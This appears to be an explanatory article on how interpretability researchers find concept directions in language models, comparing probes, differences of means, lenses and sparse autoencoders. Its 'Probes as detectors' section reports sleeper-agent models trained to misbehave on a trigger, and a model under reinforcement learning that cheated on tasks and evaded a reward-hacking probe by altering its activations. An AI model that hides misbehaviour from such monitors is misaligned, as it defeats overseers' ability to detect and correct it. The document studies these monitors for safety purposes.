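# Learned and computed directions in language model interpretability, and what it means for a lens to be derived without training

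## What a direction is and what it can be made from

A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, and its builders do not decide in advance what those numbers stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, try to find out afterwards. One of their main tools is the direction, a vector that stands for one concept and has as many entries as the model's internal vectors. A researcher can use a good direction for truthfulness to check whether the model internally represents a statement as true, or to push the model toward true answers.

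Researchers obtain directions in several ways, such as training a small classifier on examples that people have labelled or applying a formula to the finished model. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a formula. At least one group that builds on it calls its own method "training-free". That phrase can mean several things, and only some of them apply to the J-lens.

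### The vectors inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts out encoding little more than which token stands there. Each layer then changes it in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add to the vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

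$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some normalisation steps. It follows that the vector at any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position an activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final vector, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The row for "Paris" is therefore a direction that the model itself uses to compute its output. The further the final vector points along that row, the higher "Paris" scores as the next word.

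Earlier layers have no such list of named rows. Looking at single coordinates does not help much, because no operation in the residual stream singles out one coordinate axis. Rotating all the vectors and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the computation unchanged. Models may also store more concepts than their vectors have coordinates, which would force concepts to share coordinates. So researchers look for directions that combine many coordinates, on the working assumption that a concept corresponds to one such direction. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. The days of the week are a known exception, because some models arrange them in a circle, which needs two dimensions.

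### Reading and writing

A researcher reads with a direction $w$ by taking its inner product with an activation, $w^\top h$, and treating the result as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. A researcher writes with a direction $v$ by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ during a run, then running the remaining layers on the new activation. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept.

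Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used its vectors both to read a model's activations and to change them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens vector for "Soccer" gave a high reading, and the model answered "Soccer". When they ran the prompt again and replaced the part of each activation that lay along the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

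One vector served both purposes there, but this is not guaranteed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why using a change of coordinates. If activations have two coordinates and the first is recorded in units half as large, the activation (3, 1) becomes (6, 1). A writing direction is a difference between two activations, so it changes in the same way, and (1, 1) becomes (2, 1). The reading direction (1, 1) gave 3 + 1 = 4 on the original activation, and to give 4 on the new one it must become (0.5, 1). The two directions were equal before the change and differ after it, although the model is the same. In general, when $h$ becomes $Ah$, a writing direction $v$ becomes $Av$ and a reading direction $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$.

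A computer stores reading directions and writing directions as arrays of the same length, so code will accept either one in place of the other. Substituting one for the other assumes a particular inner product, though people usually don't state that assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes earlier work by Park and co-authors in which a specially chosen "causal inner product" reconciles the two roles. The ordinary inner product is not guaranteed to do this. A J-lens vector is originally a reading direction, since it is a row of a matrix that turns activations into token scores. Adding it to an activation uses it as a writing direction, and the "Rugby" answer is evidence that this can work.

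In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In every case, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered the model. The best layer for each task can also differ. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), detection in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B worked best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. In another of the study's three architectures, steering worked best at a later layer than detection, so there is no simple rule for predicting one layer from the other.

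### Two questions behind "learned or computed"

Some common methods produce one direction at a time. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a chosen property from labeled activations. The difference of means is the average activation on examples with a property minus the average on examples without it. Other methods produce a set of directions. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary.

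A lens also supplies one direction for each token in the vocabulary and turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) described in *interpreting GPT*, applies $W_U$ to an intermediate activation as though it were the final one. The tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first passes the activation through a map trained for that layer. The J-lens replaces this trained map with a matrix of averaged derivatives.

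Calling a method learned or computed conflates how it chooses the numbers in a direction with where the information in those numbers comes from. A method can choose the numbers by minimising a loss, which means adjusting them step by step to reduce some measure of error, or by applying a fixed formula. The information can come from human labels, activations, the model's weights, or derivatives, which measure how much an output changes when an activation changes slightly.

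| Method | How it chooses the numbers | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Formula: use $W_U$ unchanged | Weights |
| J-lens | Formula: average the derivatives, multiply by $W_U$ | Derivatives on unlabelled text, and weights |
| Difference of means | Formula: subtract one average from another | Activations and labels |
| Linear probe | Loss: error in predicting the label | Activations and labels |
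| Tuned lens | Loss: mismatch with the model's final output | Activations and the model's own outputs, and weights |
| Sparse autoencoder | Loss: reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Unlabelled activations |
| Principal components | Formula: matrix decomposition | Unlabelled activations |

The difference of means shows why the two columns need to stay separate. It counts as computed because it takes one subtraction and no optimiser, but it still depends on human judgement, since the labels supply all of its connection to the concept. Swapping the two labels reverses the direction, and shuffling them at random leaves little but noise. The sparse autoencoder needs a great deal of training but no labels, so its directions are learned without anyone specifying what to look for.

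The distinction between minimising a loss and applying a formula is also less sharp than it appears in the table. Principal components solve an optimisation problem, capturing as much variance as possible, which has an exact solution. Sadeghi and Becker use another direction of this kind, the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means and $\Sigma_W$ measures how widely examples of the same class spread. If both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, an optimiser training a logistic-regression probe on unlimited data would find the same direction.

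Computing a direction with a formula makes the result repeatable. Two people who apply the same formula to the same model and data get the same numbers, up to rounding. Sparse autoencoders do not guarantee this, and Barez and colleagues list features that change with the random seed among the method's known failures. But a formula can also produce the same artefact every time, so repeatability does not show that the model uses the direction.

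All three lenses need no labels because the vocabulary already supplies names. The row of $W_U$ for "Soccer" is already tied to that word, and each lens gives the same name to a direction at an earlier layer. As a result, a lens in its basic form has directions only for concepts that fit in a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens. A researcher who sees only "photo" in the readout cannot tell which word it belongs to.

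### Four meanings of "without training"

Every direction in the table depends on training in one sense, because the language model was itself trained. The claim that a method works "without training" refers to what is done after the model is frozen. It could mean that the method minimises no loss, needs no labels, needs no data, or leaves the researcher no choices to make.

The J-lens is derived without minimizing a loss. Gurnee and colleagues ran a thousand prompts through the model, took the derivatives of the final-layer vectors with respect to the activations at an earlier layer, and averaged them. This uses backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training, but it doesn't update any parameters.

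The lens also meets the no-labels condition. The prompts are ordinary text of the kind that models see in pretraining, and nobody marks them for any property.

A requirement of *no data* excludes the J-lens, which is computed by averaging over text, but allows the logit lens, which needs only $W_U$. The J-lens seems to need little text, however. The documentation of *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the paper, gives 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens as the paper's setting and describes about 100 prompts as usable. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports fits of a related lens on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. One prompt was enough to show the broad difference between early and late layers, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000. That comparison covers the overall geometry of the directions, so the direction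 of any one token could still shift.

The J-lens most clearly fails the criterion of *no choices*. Someone has to pick the corpus, the prompt length, the layers, the token positions to average over and the point at which to stop. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes such choices in its appendix. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers used 2,880 contexts from their own task, cut each to 1,024 tokens, left out a 414-token instruction that all of them shared, and stopped once the average changed by less than 0.2%. For a second model, with much longer reasoning chains, they used 144 contexts and nine layers. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 616 sequences and applied it, unchanged, to three later versions of the model. That may be reasonable, but it is a choice that the formula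 does not determine.

Researchers also make choices after the lens is built. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) combine J-lens vectors into directions for four kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence. They call the method training-free, and it is in the sense that it optimises nothing and uses no correctness labels. But they also chose the four categories and took the words for doubt and certainty from published word lists. Human judgement about what uncertainty looks like enters through the vocabulary, whereas a probe would take it from labelled examples.

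These four senses explain why the literature seems to contradict itself. The companion code calls its function `jlens.fit`. The *jacobian lens* download page describes its lenses as "pre-fitted" and, one sentence later, as trained. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, write that their J-lenses "are trained on the same 200 examples". All three sources are describing an average of derivatives over a sample of text. "Fitting" is a fair word for estimating something from a sample, and "training" is technically defensible, since the mean of a set of matrices is also the matrix with the smallest total squared distance to them. But unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens is not given a target output to match.

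### Present or used

If a direction reads a concept from a model's activations with high accuracy, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe will find those leftovers as readily as information the model uses.

The J-lens looks better suited to identifying causal effects, because it is computed from derivatives, and a derivative describes an effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues present it as a measure of first-order causal effect, but *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* treats J-lens readouts as descriptive and not as evidence of causal use. Both positions are defensible. The averaged derivative estimates how a small change along a direction would affect the output, on average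 across many contexts. A readout on one prompt shows that the activation has a component along that direction. Neither shows that the component affected the model's answer on that prompt.

In a few cases, the architecture shows that a model uses a particular direction. The model multiplies by the rows of $W_U$ at the final layer, so it uses those directions there. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed so that the same is true for concepts. Each concept has a vector among the model's parameters, and the model uses that vector to form its predictions. In an ordinary transformer, a direction extracted for a concept at a middle layer is an estimate that varies with the extraction procedure.

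Researchers usually test such estimates with an intervention. They change the activation along the direction and see whether the output changes as predicted. Removing a direction may change nothing because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. If adding it works, the direction has an effect, but it may be only one of several structures that carry the concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal, where a single direction can turn a model's refusals on or off without being the only way the model represents refusal. A large enough change to the activation may also disturb the model in ways unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker guard against this by comparing directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In their experiments on abstention, where they steer models toward answering "I don't know",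 they also include a random direction at the same level of disturbance.

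## Directions found from labelled examples: probes and differences of means

To find a direction for a concept, researchers usually collect texts that have it and texts that lack it. Linear probes and differences of means both use these labelled examples, and they often detect the concept about equally well. The two vectors can still point in quite different directions, because a probe is trained to separate the classes as well as possible, while a difference of means is the average activation of one class minus that of the other.

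### Training a linear probe

The researcher runs each text through the frozen model and saves the activation at one layer, either at the last token or at every token. Each saved activation $h_i$ gets a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and a single number $b$, and it turns an activation into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h_i + b)}}.$$

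Training then adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The sum is the logistic loss, which grows quickly when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong class. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Activations have thousands of entries, and researchers often have only a few hundred examples. When the entries outnumber the examples, some $w$ almost always separates the training classes perfectly, and usually many do. The penalty ensures that there is a single best $w$, because without it the loss would keep falling as a separating $w$ grew longer.

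At that answer the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,h_i .$$

So the probe's direction is a weighted sum of the training activations, with the most weight on the examples it predicts worst. If $\lambda$ is very large, $w$ stays close to zero and every $p_i$ stays close to one half. With equally many examples in each class, the sum is then close to a multiple of the difference of means. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the easy examples contribute less and the sum depends mostly on the examples near the boundary. The regularisation setting therefore changes the probe's direction as well as its accuracy.

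### The same labels through a formula

Linear discriminant analysis, like the difference of means $\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, needs no optimiser. It computes $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives noisy coordinates less weight and uses the correlations among them to cancel noise. The result points in the same direction as the Fisher discriminant, which uses the within-class covariance matrix, provided both matrices are invertible.

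Both formulas still depend on the labels, and shuffling the labels shows how much of a result comes from them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes this test for probes that predict whether a model's answers to medical questions are correct. The probes are measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on the real labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488.

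The shuffle shows that the probe was not just fitting noise, but it does not establish the paper's conclusion that the probe detects correctness and not spurious structure. If correct answers also tended to be shorter, for example, shuffling would break the link between length and label too, and a probe that detected only length would fail the test in the same way.

### Why decoding weights are not what the model writes

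An example with two coordinates shows how the best decoder and the difference of means come apart. Let a concept $s$ be either $+1$ or $-1$, let $n$ be noise that averages zero and has nothing to do with $s$, and let the activation be

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n .$$

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the perfect decoder is $(1, -1)$. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, and the decoder gives it a weight of $-1$ only because it measures the noise in the first. The class averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so the difference of means is $(2, 0)$.

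The difference of means detects the concept less accurately than the decoder here, but it better describes how the activation depends on the concept. Projecting the activation onto it gives $2(s+n)$, and if the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the sign of that number is right only about 84% of the time. However, changing $s$ from $-1$ to $+1$ while holding $n$ fixed moves the activation by exactly $(2, 0)$, which is the difference of means. Adding the decoder's direction, $(1, -1)$, produces the same increase of 2 in $x_1 - x_2$, but it also lowers $n$ by 1. If $n$ stood for the formality of the text, steering with the decoder would change the tone along with the concept.

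Neuroscientists train linear decoders to predict what a person is seeing or doing from brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) point out that a sensor with a large weight in such a decoder does not necessarily carry the signal. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) makes the same point about brain scans, where a small region with no information of its own can get a large weight because it shares noise with an informative one.

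Haufe and colleagues also gave a way back. For a single concept, multiplying the decoder by the covariance matrix recovers the direction along which the concept shows up in the data. In the example, with noise of variance 1,

$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Conversely, $\Sigma^{-1}(2,0) = (2,-2)$, which is the decoder again. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply this to neural networks and call the decoder a filter and the difference of means a pattern. They note that the two point the same way when the activations vary equally in every direction. It is also enough for $\Sigma$ to scale $\Delta\mu$ without changing its direction.

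A change of coordinates also pulls reading and writing directions apart, but here the coordinates stay fixed and correlated noise is enough.

Fel and colleagues tested which direction works better for changing what a classifier relies on. They used pictures in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained classifiers on features from the vision model DINOv2, with a penalty for relying on a background direction, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest. That accuracy was only about 61% to 63% when they estimated the direction as a Fisher discriminant, but above 94% when they used the difference of means. Directions somewhat beyond the difference of means, which give extra weight to how much the activations vary, did about as well. The result comes from one dataset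 and a vision model, but it is what the two-coordinate example predicts, because a classifier penalized along the decoder can still use the background through coordinates to which the decoder gives little weight.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe's accuracy also depends on how much the probe can learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

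A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network did slightly better on the control task than on the real task. For parts of speech, shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not reliably help.

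Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise.

That explanation also points to a weakness in the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and found that it reached 74.48% on random tags even though the paper's other evidence suggested it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help a probe learn random labels. An activation that clearly identifies its word makes any word-by-word list of labels easier to learn, including a random one. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe's accuracy,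 but it does not show that the activations lack the property.

### Removing what a probe finds

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, and measuring the effect on its predictions. They first trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations. They then projected the activations so that this classifier could no longer extract any information from them, and trained a new classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no linear classifier could do much better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

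Removing many directions could harm BERT's predictions regardless of what information those directions held, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Accuracy of the probe (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
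| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe found where phrases start and end with over 80% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did no harm. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can hold information without using it. Elazar and colleagues also report no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the harm from removing the information, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to establish that.

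The phrase result is also limited to runs in which BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a point. The experiment altered only the activations that feed the prediction layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

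The large drops also need careful interpretation. For grammatical dependency, the procedure removed 738 directions from activations with 768 entries, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

Part of the reason may be that the procedure removes decoders. In the two-coordinate example, projecting out the decoder $(1, -1)$ leaves both coordinates equal to $s/2 + n$. A new probe could still detect the concept, with about 69% accuracy if the noise has variance 1. The procedure would then remove the new probe's direction too, which would erase both $s$ and $n$. Projecting out the difference of means would have removed $s$ in one step and kept $n$.

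Elazar and colleagues partly checked for this unintended damage by giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so in the second case the procedure had also removed other information.

Linear removal can also remove too little. Fel and colleagues applied a related method, LEACE, at a middle layer of DINOv2 while training the model. Afterwards, a new linear probe at that layer could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. So when a linear probe in the middle of a deep network does no better than chance, the model may still be using the information, contrary to what Elazar and colleagues had reasoned.

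### Probes, means and autoencoders on one benchmark

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of direction on the same 500 concepts, at two layers in each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, it used 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that did not.

They tested detection on new examples. For steering, they added the direction to the model's activations while it followed ordinary instructions, and had another language model grade the results from 0 to 2. The grade combined marks for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and a low mark on any one pulled the whole grade down.

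| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means did equally well at detection, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. Both vectors had length one, and Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept and method, so most of the gap must come from the vectors' directions. We would expect this from the argument about decoding weights, though the benchmark did not test that explanation directly.

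Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector to both detect a concept and steer the model toward it. It detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered far better than either the probe or the difference of means. A single direction can therefore do both jobs reasonably well if it is trained for both. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept was still the most effective way to steer it.

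The sparse autoencoders did poorly, but their features came with automatically written descriptions, some of which were bad. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) got better steering by selecting the features whose activity best predicted the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. On several of the forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it also scored higher on these tags than on the original concepts, so part of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Both ways of selecting features needed labels, even though the autoencoders were trained without them.

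### Confounded labels and changed data

AxBench also has a confound, a difference between the two classes other than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the training texts that contained a concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those that did not. A direction fitted to these labels could partly track which model wrote the text. The test set partly controls for this by including texts by GPT-4o-mini that use a related word in a different sense. Even so, counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, so a high detection score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a direction captures more than the concept's vocabulary.

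The difference of means is especially vulnerable to confounds because it includes everything that differs on average between the classes. Suppose that in the two-coordinate example the noise averages $+0.5$ when $s$ is $+1$ and $-0.5$ when $s$ is $-1$. The difference of means becomes $(3, 1)$, which mixes the concept with the confound, while $x_1 - x_2$ still gives $s$ exactly. Probes are vulnerable too, since no probe could separate the concept from the confound if $x_2$ were missing from the data. The best protection is to collect examples in which the confound varies independently of the label, as Fel and colleagues did by putting the same birds on both backgrounds.

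In a well-known case, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained to tell true statements from false ones failed on simple negations, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Marks and Tegmark concluded that such probes may have found features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

More recent studies report similar failures. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on text collections they had not been trained on. The paper attributes this drop to cues such as language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes performed poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

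When a probe fails on new data, the information may be missing from the activations, or it may be present in a different form. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) separates these possibilities for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes did well when trained and tested on the same dataset, but probes trained on other datasets often failed, particularly when the answers were long. The activations held the information in every case, but its relation to the direction changed, so it would be misleading, at least for these models, to speak of "the correctness direction".

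Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up which obligation belongs to which person or thing in its prompt. The researchers kept the trained probes fixed and changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material. Across six models, the probes detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did under each change, by 0.100 on average. The exception was OLMoE-1B-7B, whose probe did worse than the model's confidence in some of the tests and also had the smallest advantage on the original data.

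A probe can still work after the model is changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) took probes for harmful requests from base models in four families and applied them to two successors of each, a reasoning model and a chat model. The direction for harmfulness had rotated by up to 35 degrees, yet the probes ranked requests about as well as before. This is encouraging for reusing probes, but it also shows that accuracy only loosely constrains a probe's direction, since vectors 35 degrees apart can perform almost equally well. In an independent set, the same probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

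A more careful shuffle can test for a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved any link between position and success. All 50 of the main probes still beat their shuffled versions, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't rule out confounds that the researchers didn't control for.

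### Probes as detectors

Someone using a probe as an alarm may not need to know whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues defend probes on these grounds, citing a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The study used a handful of question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered with either "yes" or "no", and computed the difference of means between the two kinds of answer. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but the resulting direction still separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

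Barez and colleagues report the explanation that the trigger moved the activations so far that many different directions would have separated the two groups. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether this direction represents danger or deception. That may not matter for an alarm, as long as triggered and ordinary prompts stay just as far apart when the alarm is in use. But experiments on a model deliberately trained to misbehave cannot show whether the gap would be as wide in a model that came to misbehave without anyone planning it.

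Unlike an explanation, a detector can therefore rely on correlation alone, but the correlation must hold on the data the detector is used on. The study of harmful-request probes found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. It recommends that anyone who deploys such a probe recalibrate it and measure false alarms on their own data.

Training can also break the correlation. Fel and colleagues used a probe for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on its task, as part of the training signal in reinforcement learning. The model cheated less. But when training could also lower the probe's score directly by changing the activations, the original probe became much worse at detecting cheating. A new linear probe, trained on labelled activations from the changed model, could detect it.

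## Directions learned without labels: the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and component analysis

A probe or a difference of means can only find a concept that someone has thought to label. Methods that learn from unlabelled text need another target, such as the model's own output or the activation itself. Matching any such target is different from finding what later layers use, and most of the methods' known failures come from that difference.

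### Training the tuned lens

The logit lens in effect assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. Belrose and colleagues describe two problems with this. What the later layers add may be far from zero on average, so that the model comes to rely on it as a constant. Activations also vary along different directions at different layers, and the mismatch grows with the distance between the layers. The tuned lens corrects the first problem with a vector $b_\ell$ and the second with a matrix $A_\ell$:

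$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the model's own final normalisation step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. Training changes only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, which start as the identity matrix and zero. These starting values give the logit lens.

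The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution over the next token, $p$, and the lens's distribution, $q_\ell$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)} .$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the lens assigns low probability to a token that has high probability under the model. Belrose and colleagues averaged this loss over ordinary text, taken from the model's pretraining validation set where they could get it. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 65 million tokens in all. Training the lenses for every layer of a model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

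The tuned lens repaired several failures of the logit lens. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability the lens gave each token over a large sample of text and comparing the averages with those from the model's final output. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits for most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better in every model they tried. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

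### What the loss rewards

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output rather than the true next token, so that training would not reward it for learning more than the model had learned. The lens may still rely on different parts of the activation than the later layers do.

Suppose the model's final score for a token is $z = u + v$. The first part, $u$, is already present in the activation, while $v$ arrives in a later layer through attention to another position. The activation also contains a leftover coordinate $r$ that no later layer reads. Let $v$ and $r$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let them agree 90% of the time, and let $u$ be independent of both. The linear prediction of $z$ with the smallest squared error is then

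$$\hat z = u + 0.8\,r .$$

The KL loss would give $r$ a different weight, but still a positive one. Yet changing $r$ would not change $z$, so the derivative of $z$ with respect to $r$ is zero. This is why Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the tuned lens's objective "correlational rather than causal".

Belrose and colleagues tested how much this matters in a real model. They searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens's output, then removed each one from the model's activations by replacing the component along it with its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little influence on the model, as a leftover like $r$ would. So the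 lens does not seem to rely heavily on unused leftovers, at least at that layer.

The tuned lens has another problem that this test would not detect. It is trained to match the model's final output at every layer, so a lens with zero loss would show that output at every layer. If the model computes an intermediate step but gives it almost no probability in the final output, the loss penalises the lens for ranking that step highly.

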